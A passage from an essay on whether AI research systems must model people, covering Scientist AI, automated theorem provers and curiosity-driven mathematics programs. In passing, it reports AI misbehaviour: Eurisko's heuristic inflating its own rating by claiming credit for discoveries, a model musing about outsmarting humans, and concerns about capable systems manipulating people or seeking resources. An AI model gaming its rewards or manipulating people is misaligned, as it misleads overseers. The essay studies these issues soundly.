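Doing without a model of people has both safety benefits and risks. Rewarding a system only for results keeps information about people out, but it leaves the system free to reach those results by methods that nobody intended or understands. Garrabrant considered this risk different in kind from manipulation and wanted researchers to study both. Shah preferred to focus on overseeing systems that do learn from people, and thought this approach was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

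Shah also doubted that a system's ignorance of people would protect them for long. He mostly accepted that a somewhat superhuman system with no knowledge of people could not deceive them. But a far more capable system with goals of its own would have reason to seek resources, and so to learn about the outside world and the people in it, perhaps very quickly. The safety case for leaving out human models is therefore stronger for systems of moderate ability than for the highly capable ones that most worry safety researchers.

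### Dividing the work between people and machines

Even a machine that reasons very well about physics needs a reason to work on one problem rather than another. The most direct reply to the selection argument is that people can supply that reason, either by choosing the problem beforehand or by choosing among the results afterwards. Chemists might pick a protein involved in a disease and ask for molecules that bind to it tightly. The machine searches through millions of candidates and returns the best twenty, and the chemists decide which of those to make. The machine needs no model of why the chemists chose that target.

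*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for biology and medicine, in which scientists choose which experiments to pursue. The AI compares hypotheses with results as they accumulate and records the hypothesis behind each result.

The arrangement works best when the goals are few and stay fixed during the work, and when a reliable test shows whether the machine has met them. Zitnik stresses the importance of the test. In mathematics and in the search for better computer programs, checking a candidate takes almost no time or money. Systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. Tests in biomedicine are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of the answer.

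Suppose there are a million candidates. If each check takes a second, a thousand processors will finish in 17 minutes. If each test takes a week and a laboratory can run a hundred at a time, testing them all will take about 190 years, so the machine must reject almost every candidate without testing it. This makes the research much harder to automate, but it does not obviously make a model of people more necessary, because the machine needs good predictions about molecules and cells.

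It is harder for a research system to do without a model of people when a test gives only part of the answer. A drug might shrink tumours in mice and also make the mice sluggish. Whether it deserves further work depends partly on how patients would weigh a longer life against a more tiring one. Doctors could write a rule for that trade-off in advance, and the system could apply it without modelling patients. But a long project may involve hundreds of such trade-offs, and nobody will think of all of them beforehand.

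Changing goals cause similar trouble. The graph theorist who received α ≤ n − τ needed one repair to her request. She could make three over a few days without the machine having any information about her, but if the request needed three hundred, she would spend her time reading useless bounds and explaining what is wrong with them. A machine that could anticipate her objections would save her a great deal of work, and to do so it would need a human model to predict her judgment. The division of labour therefore depends on how many corrections a typical research goal needs, which probably varies enormously between fields.

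The reply comes under most strain when a search involves many small choices that have no test of their own. Consider a program that explores graph theory freely and decides after each result what to define or investigate next. A mathematician could not keep up with thousands of such choices a day, but she could write down a rule for the program to follow. If the rule agrees with her 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes the same choice as she would at all of twenty successive steps is

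0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

After twenty steps, the program will probably be somewhere that she would not have gone. This may not do much harm, because there may be many routes to worthwhile mathematics and hers need not be the best. She can also run the program a hundred times and keep only the most interesting outcomes. The divergence is a more serious problem if worthwhile results are rare and lie close to the path that a person with good taste would follow. Then nearly all the runs will end in uninteresting places, and choosing among them will not help much.

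Choosing among results after the program has produced them fits with the argument about audits. If the program has no model of the mathematician's taste, a result that interests her is less likely to have been tailored to please her, which makes her selection more trustworthy. But the program also has no model of which steps she finds obvious or which terms she has never met, so she may take far longer to judge each result.

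### Using what people say without sharing their aims

A machine could study people as it studies everything else, without taking on their goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has proposed such a design, called Scientist AI, and founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, to develop it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two main parts. One generates theories that might explain the available observations, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. The system does not act to achieve goals of its own.

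An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, including text in which people flatter, deceive or try to save themselves. Scientist AI would use the same text as evidence. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, describes the change as replacing "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?" If a paper states that a compound lowers blood pressure, the system records that its authors said so. It treats whether the compound does lower blood pressure as a separate, hidden fact that might help to explain why they said it.

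Suppose the system initially gives the claim about the compound a probability of 10%. Researchers who study such a compound would publish the claim 80% of the time if it were true and, because positive results are easier to publish, 20% of the time if it were false. One paper multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the probability to 31%. A second, independent paper raises it to 64%. If the second paper merely repeats the first group's data, the probability stays at 31%. A program that imitated the literature would encounter two papers making the same confident claim. To get the right answer, Scientist AI needs to model why researchers publish what they do.

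The system therefore contains a model of people, potentially a very detailed one. Bengio and colleagues argue that the system can model agents, including deceptive ones, without being an agent, much as a biologist can study predators without being one. They also think it could design good experiments without the reward-based training that produces goal-seeking behaviour, because its probabilities would show which experiments would best distinguish between competing theories.

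Kumar and Garrabrant favoured addressing the safety worry by withholding the knowledge that manipulation requires. Bengio's design instead gives the system that knowledge and tries to remove any motive for using it. Garrabrant's doubts about inspection apply here, since an inspector would have to distinguish a system that models manipulation in order to predict it from one that is preparing to manipulate.

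*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) answers this kind of doubt with an argument about training. The trainers reward the predictor only for how well it explains a fixed set of data, never for what happens as a result of its answers. Separate code, which people can inspect, controls how the predictions are used and withholds any answer that the predictor itself rates as too likely to cause harm. To do serious damage despite this check, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training rewards that.

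The main theorem puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Before any training, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into groups that would score about equally well in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The theorem does not supply these values. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect that R is tiny and C is not too large, but their arguments concern systems that nobody has built yet. The result also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

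Before training, direct observations in the source material must also be separated from things that people merely said. Bengio and colleagues list what this important step must achieve, but they have no finished algorithm for it. They also assume that a system trained mostly on human claims will learn to reason correctly about the facts behind them, and they acknowledge that this needs testing.

LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars for this work, which will pay for more researchers, computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin. According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI will first act as a guardrail, estimating whether an action by another AI system would cause harm and blocking it if the risk is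 too high. Under the 2025 plan, developers would build an early guardrail by adapting an existing language model, and only a later system would learn from scratch in the new way. It may be some time before anyone can see how well the full design does research.

Even a finished Scientist AI would leave the choice of research goals to someone else. Bengio and colleagues discuss sentences that look like factual claims but express preferences, such as "Red is the best color." The system would record who said such a sentence without treating it as a fact about colours. If the value claim is right, "this theorem is interesting" may be a sentence of the same kind. Scientist AI could then estimate, perhaps very well, how likely specialists in matching theory are to use the theorem within five years. But it could not determine whether such use is what makes a theorem worth having. Someone would have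 to decide that, and either ask the system the right questions or write the standard into the code that uses its answers.

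## Theorem provers given their problems by people

A machine is most likely to succeed without modeling people when it proves theorems, because a person can supply a statement that mathematicians already care about and a proof assistant can confirm that the machine has proved it. How much a success shows about whether AI systems must model human perspectives depends on who chose the problem and how much human text the solver learned from.

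### A proof from a program that had read nothing

In 1933 the mathematician Edward Huntington published three equations from which the whole of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", follows. If + stands for "or" and n for "not", two of the equations say that order and grouping make no difference to +. The other is

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.

Herbert Robbins soon conjectured that a simpler equation could replace it:

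n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

Both equations hold in ordinary logic. The hard part was proving that Huntington's equation follows from Robbins's together with the rules about order and grouping. According to *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996), neither Robbins nor Huntington could find a proof, and the logician Alfred Tarski later studied the problem with his students.

EQP, William McCune's theorem-proving program at Argonne National Laboratory, found the proof on 10 October 1996. The program assumed the statement to be proved was false, then derived new equations by substituting equals for equals until it reached a contradiction. To keep the search manageable, it discarded any equation above a preset size. It ran for about eight days on one processor and used about 30 megabytes of memory. McCune then used EQP's output to guide another prover to a fully detailed proof, which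 a very simple program checked.

EQP had no training data, but people had simplified the problem and guided the search. In the early 1980s Steve Winker looked for extra conditions that would make Robbins's equation sufficient. He proved that one such condition was the existence of two elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C), so EQP only had to show that such a pair always exists. McCune also chose the limits on the search. These contributions made the problem much easier, but they gave the program no information about mathematicians' opinions.

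So a theorem prover with no model of human perspectives can settle a question that mathematicians have cared about for sixty years. EQP's result leaves open whether a machine could have come up with the question, because Robbins had already posed it.

### Learning which step to try

A search like EQP's quickly becomes hopeless when a proof needs something not given in the problem. To prove that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, for example, it helps to add the midpoint of the base. One could add infinitely many other points, but a good geometer has a sense of which might help.

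AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system, acquired such a sense without human examples. Trinh, Wu and colleagues described its training in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024):

1. A program generates a random figure made of points, lines and circles.
2. A deduction engine applies fixed rules to derive every fact it can about the figure.
3. For each fact, the program works backwards to find the smallest part of the figure that the proof needs.
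4. It marks any points that the proof uses but the statement of the fact does not require.
5. A language model learns to suggest those extra points when given only the statement.

This process produced about 100 million theorems with proofs, of which about 9 million needed extra points. When AlphaGeometry receives a new problem, it first runs the deduction engine. If the engine finds no proof, the language model adds a point and the engine runs again. The system solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The best earlier program had solved 10, and the average gold medallist would have solved about 26.

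The language model in AlphaGeometry was trained only on a special notation for geometry, with no English sentences or human proofs. People supplied the notation, the deduction rules and the test problems. In this narrow field, a machine can therefore learn something like a mathematician's intuition from mathematics alone.

While building AlphaGeometry 2, Chervonyi and colleagues (2025) trained two models on artificial geometry proofs, one from scratch and one that had already learned from general mathematical data. The second model began with a lower error, but the two eventually reached the same level. At least for this task, enough artificial proofs made up for the lack of earlier mathematical training.

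AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, covers far more of mathematics and relied more on human work. Its developers first trained a language model on code and mathematical text, then on steps from human-written Lean proofs. A separate model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. During each attempt, the language model proposed next steps, a search program explored the promising ones, and Lean checked them. Proofs verified by Lean earned a reward. The developers trained the model on its successes and had it retry the unsettled statements, so it gradually managed harder ones. For the most difficult contest problems, AlphaProof also practised on variations of the problem.

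At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42, equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into formal language. The systems took up to three days on some problems, whereas the students had nine hours in total.

No human rated AlphaProof's proofs as it practised. But it started from human text, so its success doesn't show whether a model without that start could have made any progress.

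### A famous conjecture and a well-read solver

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose models had disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. The problem is to place n points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid, shrunk or stretched by a well-chosen factor. Since

65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7²,

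a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes all those distances equal to one. The number 1,105 does better and gives each such point 32 partners, because it is a sum of two squares in more ways. As the grid grows, however, the number of partners grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

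The model proved that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangements of n points contain at least n^(1+δ) pairs at distance one, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified proof. It replaces the grid with points from a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. A whole number f measures the complexity of each system. The resulting arrangement has n points, where n is at most B^f, and each point has on average at least A^f partners. A and B are constants greater than one, so

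partners per point ≥ A^f ≥ n^(log A / log B),

which is a fixed power of n. The hard part is to keep A above one as f grows. Erdős had used a single number system and more and more prime numbers. The model instead fixed the primes and changed the number system, so that each prime split into more and more factors.

Mathematicians checked the proof, and *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version that assumes only two earlier published results.

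People clearly chose this problem. Erdős posed it in 1946 and eventually offered $500 for an answer. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, put it on a "Top 10" list about a month before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI ran the model on a collection of these problems to test its abilities. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who also commented on the proof, notes that nobody intervened after giving the trained model the problem.

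The solver had also learned a great deal from mathematicians. Its proof depends on ideas number theorists had published over several decades. Victor Wang thinks the model's written reasoning probably shows it using papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Melanie Matchett Wood complains that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related work. She points out that readers would assume a human author who left out such work had never seen it, but that this makes little sense for a model trained on the literature.

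But knowledge of the literature was not enough. Bloom says a mathematician would have needed to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number systems were worth exploring, and know the relevant theory. Human text most obviously helps with the last of these. Trying to disprove the conjecture meant going against what most experts believed. Gowers had thought about the problem a little and never considered that the conjecture might be false, whereas most of the model's reasoning consisted of attempts to build a counterexample.

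A solver that predicted expert opinion and followed it would have spent its time looking for a proof that does not exist. But a solver could also use that prediction to look where experts had not. The disproof does not show whether the model used such a prediction or simply tried both to prove and to disprove the statement.

Gowers suggests a way to measure how hard such a proof is to find. Imagine giving an expert a series of hints, encoded in k bits, that lets them reconstruct the proof in time t. Someone without the hints could try all 2^k possible hint sequences, so he takes the difficulty to be roughly

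2^k + t.

The hint "Look for a counterexample" might count as only one bit, though Gowers would count it as more because it was so surprising. He guesses that the hints needed for the unit distance proof are fairly short in total. If they came to ten bits, there would be 1,024 sequences to try, which would be tedious for a person but easy for a machine. These bits describe how to solve a given problem, so they differ from the bits needed to choose one theorem from a long list. The number of bits still depends on human text, because Gowers measures difficulty for an expert who already knows the literature. A solver with no knowledge of number fields would need a much longer set of hints.

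Another system later arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's construction. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a group of agents that ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access and got there after 15 rounds of exploration. The two systems may have agreed because the mathematics itself leads to that structure, or because companies train their models on much of the same published mathematics.

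### Thirty thousand choices on the way to Fermat

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem involved tens of thousands of choices, far too many for a person to make. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than two. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents took 11 days to write a complete version in Lean, in about 13 million lines of code.

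According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics for the project beyond a one-line statement of the goal. They occasionally commented on priorities, for instance by asking the AI agents to finish one of Barry Mazur's theorems soon. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked whether they were true, and posted them on a shared dependency graph, which they used to decide what to prove next. Anthropic reports that the agents proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof.

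The agents could make these choices by asking what the final theorem required. On the fifth day, for example, Claude had argued that an operator had a technical property called compactness, but then noticed that the statement it was working on followed without that property. A better model of mathematicians' tastes would have helped little with this decision. The Fermat project therefore supports the reply that frequent choices do not always need a human standard, provided there is a fixed goal to judge them by.

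It supports that reply less strongly than the 97% suggests, because mathematicians had already found the proof. The agents followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, and adapted 106 files from earlier human projects. They also drew on their training. At one point Claude worked out why the prime number 5 needs special care in the argument by going through half-remembered lemmas from the original papers. Discovering the proof would probably have involved many more dead ends.

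Claude's reasoning also contains some information about mathematicians themselves. While working out which of Mazur's arguments the proof had followed, Claude noted which one people usually cite. This is a small piece of a model of people, but the agents had already finished that part of the proof. A system can evidently represent people without relying on that representation to produce its results.

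The agents needed more than mathematical ability to succeed. In Anthropic's first attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the company moved them to a platform that maintained the graph and made earlier results easy to find.

### Working through lists of open problems

Daniel Litt, who helped check the unit distance proof, contrasts mathematicians, who follow their curiosity and pick a few questions to study deeply, with the most productive AI systems, which have gone through entire lists of problems and solved some of them.

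OpenAI has since used this approach on a much larger scale. It began training a new model on 28 August 2026, and by 21 September the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. One was the Navier–Stokes problem, where the model proved that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 agents worked on the problem and that Lean has checked the result.

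The Clay Mathematics Institute had put Navier–Stokes on its list of Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, so the choice of problem again came from people. People also determined the timing. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers heard rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved and set the model to work on the rest. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been studying closely related questions with Levent Alpöge, publicly asked whether OpenAI had pursued a direction that it learned about from their work. If it had, people would have supplied part of the approach as well as the problem.

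The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October form 372 groups of results, roughly one for every eleven problems it gave the model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all of them came from one agent answering one prompt, and that the average result used computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompts. A prompt could have contained only the problem or also suggested a method, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much guidance the model received.

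OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs at an early count reported in Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

Later in the month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that the most extreme focusing of waves can last only a short time. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension, which also settled the Kakeya and restriction conjectures, two famous problems that follow from it. Yang Liang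 (2026), of the Chinese outlet DoNews, reports that the key step was a new auxiliary equation. The company obtained the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day.

The same announcement included a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, also checked in Lean. Under this hypothesis, any method for deciding whether a logical formula can be made true must, in the worst case, take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computer scientists had assumed it in hundreds of papers and used it to argue that many problems have no fast solution. As with unit distances, most experts did not expect the model's result.

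These are major results, and people knew the questions were important long before a machine answered them. After the unit distance result, OpenAI wrote that people "choose the problems that matter". The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November also answered a question that people had posed long before.

### What the solvers may have taken from human text

The 2026 models learned theorems and methods of proof from human writing, along with opinions about which problems matter and a great deal of information about how people think. Only the opinions and the information about people count as a human model.

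These solvers probably had a model of human perspectives, so their successes cannot show that such a model is unnecessary. The successes also do not show that the model was responsible for them, because the theorems and methods alone might have been enough.

There is good evidence that the mathematics in the training text matters. The Fermat project relied on published ideas. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* complains that a passage in one of OpenAI's papers closely resembles a decade-old paper that it does not cite, and argues that OpenAI must have used the older paper in training. According to SoylentNews, OpenAI staff announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had found existing solutions that Bloom did not know about. No published solution existed for the unit distance problem, but the disproof still combined published ideas.

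Published mathematics also reflects human choices about what to study, even when it contains no opinions. Number fields have a name and a large literature because generations of mathematicians found them worth studying. A model trained on the literature learns useful concepts without having to search for them among all those that mathematicians passed over. It may benefit from mathematicians' taste without having learned the reasons for it.

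Human text does not explain the whole difference between EQP and the 2026 models. The newer systems also have learned guidance and far more computing power, and some use thousands of agents at once. AlphaGeometry shows that learned guidance can work without human examples, but only in a field where a program can easily generate millions of theorems and proofs.

A cleaner test would train two large models with the same computing power and give them the same open problems. One would learn only from formal theorems and proofs, and the other would also get textbooks, reviews, correspondence and the rest of the internet. If the first model did equally well, information about people would look unnecessary for solving problems. If it did worse, the cause could still be a lack of mathematical explanations rather than a lack of information about people, so researchers would need a third model trained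 on explanations with the human opinions removed. Even the first model would be learning from theorems that people had thought worth writing down.

### Attempts to train without human examples

Another reason some researchers want AI systems to learn less from people is that imitation might limit how good the systems can become. The most famous precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its developers also trained a similar network to imitate expert players, and AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player even though that network was better at predicting professional moves.

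David Silver, who led that work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed extending the approach in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI systems are running out of useful human data and should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which by their account began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more. Practice thus added far more proofs than people had supplied, but AlphaProof may still have needed the human proofs to start.

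Silver and Sutton's proposal also uses information about people. They want rewards to come from measurements of the world, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels. Someone has to decide which measurements matter, and they suggest that a system could learn this from its users. For a person who wanted to get fitter, a system might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, then adjust the combination when the person was dissatisfied. The part of the system that made those adjustments would be a human model. Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, to build systems that learn from experience.

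*Absolute Zero* (2025) tries to train a language model to reason without human examples. The same model invents programming tasks and solves them. In some tasks, it gets a program and an input and must work out the output. In others, it gets the program and the output and must find a possible input, or gets several inputs and outputs and must write the program. A computer runs the code for each proposed task to check that it works and gives consistent results, and can then check the model's answers in the same way.

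The model earns a reward for solving tasks and another for proposing useful ones. If it solves a proposed task in a fraction p of its attempts, the proposal earns

1 − p, or nothing if p = 0.

The model receives a reward of 0.75 for proposing a task that it solves in two out of eight attempts, and no reward for one that it always or never solves. It therefore learns to propose tasks that are difficult but possible. It outperformed similar models trained on tens of thousands of examples chosen by people.

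The "zero" in the name applies only to this stage of training, because the method begins with a language model already trained on a large part of the internet, including programming lessons, worked solutions and arguments about what makes a good problem. While inventing a task, one version of the model wrote that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. Its practice with code had taught it nothing about humans, so the idea presumably came from pretraining.

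The objection is stronger if practice mostly brings out abilities the model already has. Yue and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared pretrained models with versions trained further with verifiable rewards. The further-trained versions did better when each model had one attempt at a problem, but the original versions solved more problems overall when the models had many attempts. The extra training made correct answers more frequent, but did not obviously make new kinds of answer possible. Longer training on harder problems might do more, as AlphaProof's progress suggests.

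*Absolute Zero* differs from the other systems in choosing its own tasks, but its reward for a new task depends only on how often the model can solve it. The reward is therefore the same for a pointless puzzle as for the first step towards an important algorithm, if the model solves both equally often.

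## Programs that choose their own mathematical questions

A program that chooses its own mathematical questions needs a way to choose among them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) distinguishes extrinsic rewards, which somebody specifies in advance, from intrinsic rewards, which a system generates as it explores. The simplest intrinsic reward is a point for every new situation. This works well for learning a maze, but in mathematics a program could collect points forever by proving that 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on. If a better intrinsic reward reliably picked out worthwhile mathematics without using information about people, the representation claim would be false for mathematics. Researchers have been trying to design such a reward since the 1970s.

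### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat built the Automated Mathematician, or AM, for his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford. It started with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory, such as sets, lists and equality, but no numbers. Each concept was a record with fields for its definition, examples, generalisations and interest score. AM kept an agenda of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalising an operation. A task's priority rose with the number and strength of the reasons for doing it. AM repeatedly took the highest-priority task, worked on it for a limited time and added any new tasks that arose.

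The suggestions came from 243 hand-written heuristics, or rules of thumb. According to Gangloff, they rated a concept by features such as its number of examples and its links to concepts that AM already rated highly. If AM found hardly any examples of a concept, a heuristic might propose a more general version. Another proposed looking at extreme cases. Once AM had reached numbers and multiplication, it looked for numbers with very few divisors. Only 1 has a single divisor, and the numbers with exactly two are the primes. AM later conjectured that every number greater than 1 is a product of primes in only one way, and that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. It also looked at numbers with unusually many divisors. Lenat did not know that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied these.

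AM worked without mathematical texts, but it was hard to tell how much of Lenat's own mathematical knowledge had gone into the program. In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna compared Lenat's descriptions of AM with the program details he had published and found that the two did not match well. Some rules that sounded general in English relied on special-purpose code, as did some of AM's important discoveries. Lenat could also interrupt a run to name a concept or steer AM towards it.

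Lenat and John Seely Brown gave their own account the same year, in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language LISP, and made new concepts by changing old ones slightly. In LISP, a test for whether two lists are equal checks that their first elements match and then applies the same test to the rest. Without the check on first elements, the program tests only whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of a number. LISP's design draws on the mathematical theory of functions, so a small change to a short LISP program often makes mathematical sense. As AM's concepts became more complicated, their definitions grew longer and small changes were less likely to produce anything useful.

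AM's representation therefore helped determine which ideas it explored, even before any heuristic rated them. LISP's designers had already made some mathematical ideas much easier to reach than others, although LISP encodes no views about number theory and so is not a model of humans.

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated its heuristics as concepts too, so it could create, modify and rate them. One heuristic it created searched for highly rated discoveries and added its own name to their lists of creators, which raised its rating almost to the maximum. Kumar and Garrabrant worry about systems that learn to please their human judges, but this heuristic scored well without doing anything useful even though no human was judging it. Lenat reviewed Eurisko's output as it ran and threw out poor ideas. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for its best-known success, a fleet of imaginary spaceships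 that won a national war-game tournament in 1981.

### Graffiti and HR

Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, from the 1980s, had a much narrower task. It compared numerical properties across a stored collection of graphs and proposed inequalities that held for all of them. According to Gangloff, it kept a conjecture only if earlier ones did not imply it. Pastorek's program filters its inequalities similarly. One of Graffiti's conjectures was that the average distance between two vertices of a connected graph is at most the independence number α. In a path of three vertices, the distances are 1, 1 and 2, so the average is 4/3, while α is 2. The mathematician Fan Chung published a proof of the conjecture in 1988. Fajtlowicz chose the properties to compare, and mathematicians decided which of the conjectures he circulated were worth working on.

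HR, which Simon Colton and colleagues developed in the late 1990s and named after Hardy and Ramanujan, built new concepts from old ones with a small set of rules. It scored them with several formulas, including

applicability = examples / (examples + non-examples)

comprehensibility = 1 / (number of steps used to build the concept).

There are 25 primes from 1 to 100, so the applicability of "prime" over that range is 0.25. Every number is equal to itself, and this property takes only one step to build, so it gets a perfect score on both formulas. HR therefore also used measures of novelty and surprise, and its users chose the weight of each measure.

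HR produced the concept of a refactorable number, which is a number divisible by how many divisors it has. Nine is refactorable because it has three divisors (1, 3 and 9) and is divisible by three. Colton later learned that two mathematicians had defined the same numbers in 1990. Their paper was not part of HR's input, so this is some evidence that computed measures can lead to a concept that people independently thought worth defining. But Colton had picked this concept from a great many that HR produced, and a program that defines enough properties of whole numbers will eventually match a few in the literature.

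### Compression

Later researchers have looked for a single quantity that might explain why some mathematics is interesting. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity for decades, proposed that an observation is interesting when it helps the observer compress everything it has seen so far. For a library of theorems, one can define a lemma's compression gain as

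gain = length of the library without the lemma − length with it.

Suppose a lemma takes 200 symbols to state and prove, and shortens 30 later proofs by 45 symbols each. Its gain is 30 × 45 − 200 = 1,150 symbols.

Human mathematics compresses very well. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov and colleagues, 2026) treats each definition or theorem as an abbreviation for a longer string of basic symbols. In Lean's library Mathlib, results take up about the same space on the page however many layers of abbreviation lie beneath them, but their length when written out in full grows exponentially with the number of layers.

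A rule that rewards compression would also give a very high score to

(a + b) + (c + d) = (a + c) + (b + d).

This identity can save a few steps in a huge number of algebraic proofs, but mathematicians would not find it interesting. It is still useful, so compression arguably measures a kind of value that mathematicians take for granted. Gangloff cites a network analysis of Mathlib, which similarly found that how often other proofs use a result reflects technical convenience more than depth.

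The gain also depends on the library, which people wrote. Bengio and Whitammer (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, avoid this by considering all provable statements. In their view, a good body of theorems has a short description, and many provable statements can be derived from it in a few steps. But most provable statements are as dull as α ≤ n − ν + 17, so someone would have to decide how much weight to give each one. There is also no general method for finding the shortest description of something, so the designers of any working program have to choose a particular way of compressing.

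An exploring program must also predict which topics will lead to compression later. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) show in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that past progress can guide this prediction. They prove that expected progress depends exponentially on how recently the last breakthrough occurred, and their experiments with three kinds of simple computer support this. A program could record its own progress without any information about people. However, how much progress it should expect also depends heavily on which patterns it assumes are likely before it sees any data, and its designers would again have to choose these assumptions.

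### Long proofs of short statements

Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state and needed hundreds of pages to prove. This suggests the measure

ratio = length of proof / length of statement.

Gangloff reports that in 2026 Patel and colleagues used this ratio to guide a program towards interesting theorems, and checked it against how much each theorem helps to compress a library. *Compression is all you need* defines a similar quantity and predicts exceptionally high values for landmark results such as Fermat's Last Theorem.

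Dull statements with enormous ratios of proof length to statement length are easy to find. A sentence that gives the millionth decimal digit of π takes one line, and a proof that spells out every calculation step is extremely long. A shortcut might shorten that proof, but the logician Pavel Pudlák found statements for which no shortcut exists. For a formal system for mathematics and a large number k, one such statement is that no proof of length k or less leads to a contradiction. Writing k takes only a few digits, but any proof of the statement within the system must be at least roughly √k long. If k is a trillion, the statement fits on one line and its proof needs about a million symbols. The same is true for a trillion and one, a trillion and two, and so on, and no mathematician wants each of these as a separate theorem.

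The ratio also misses some of the best theorems. Gangloff's example is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which takes only a few lines.

The ratio depends on what a proof may take for granted. If a library already contains the main theorem that Wiles proved about elliptic curves, the rest of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is fairly short, so the theorem's ratio drops. Aksenov and colleagues suggest expanding every proof into basic symbols as an alternative. This would strongly reward theorems like Fermat's, but the lengths would still depend on which axioms and symbols people had chosen as basic.

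### Statements that a program can barely prove

A program can also measure difficulty by trying to prove a statement many times. In *STP*, short for Self-play Theorem Prover, Dong and Ma (2025) used one language model both to propose conjectures in a formal language and to prove them. For each conjecture c, they calculated

pass rate of c = correct proofs / attempted proofs.

The model was trained to propose more conjectures like those it had proved in at least one attempt but no more than a quarter of its attempts. If it made 32 attempts at a conjecture, for example, between one and eight had to succeed. As the model got better at proving, old conjectures became too easy and it had to propose harder ones.

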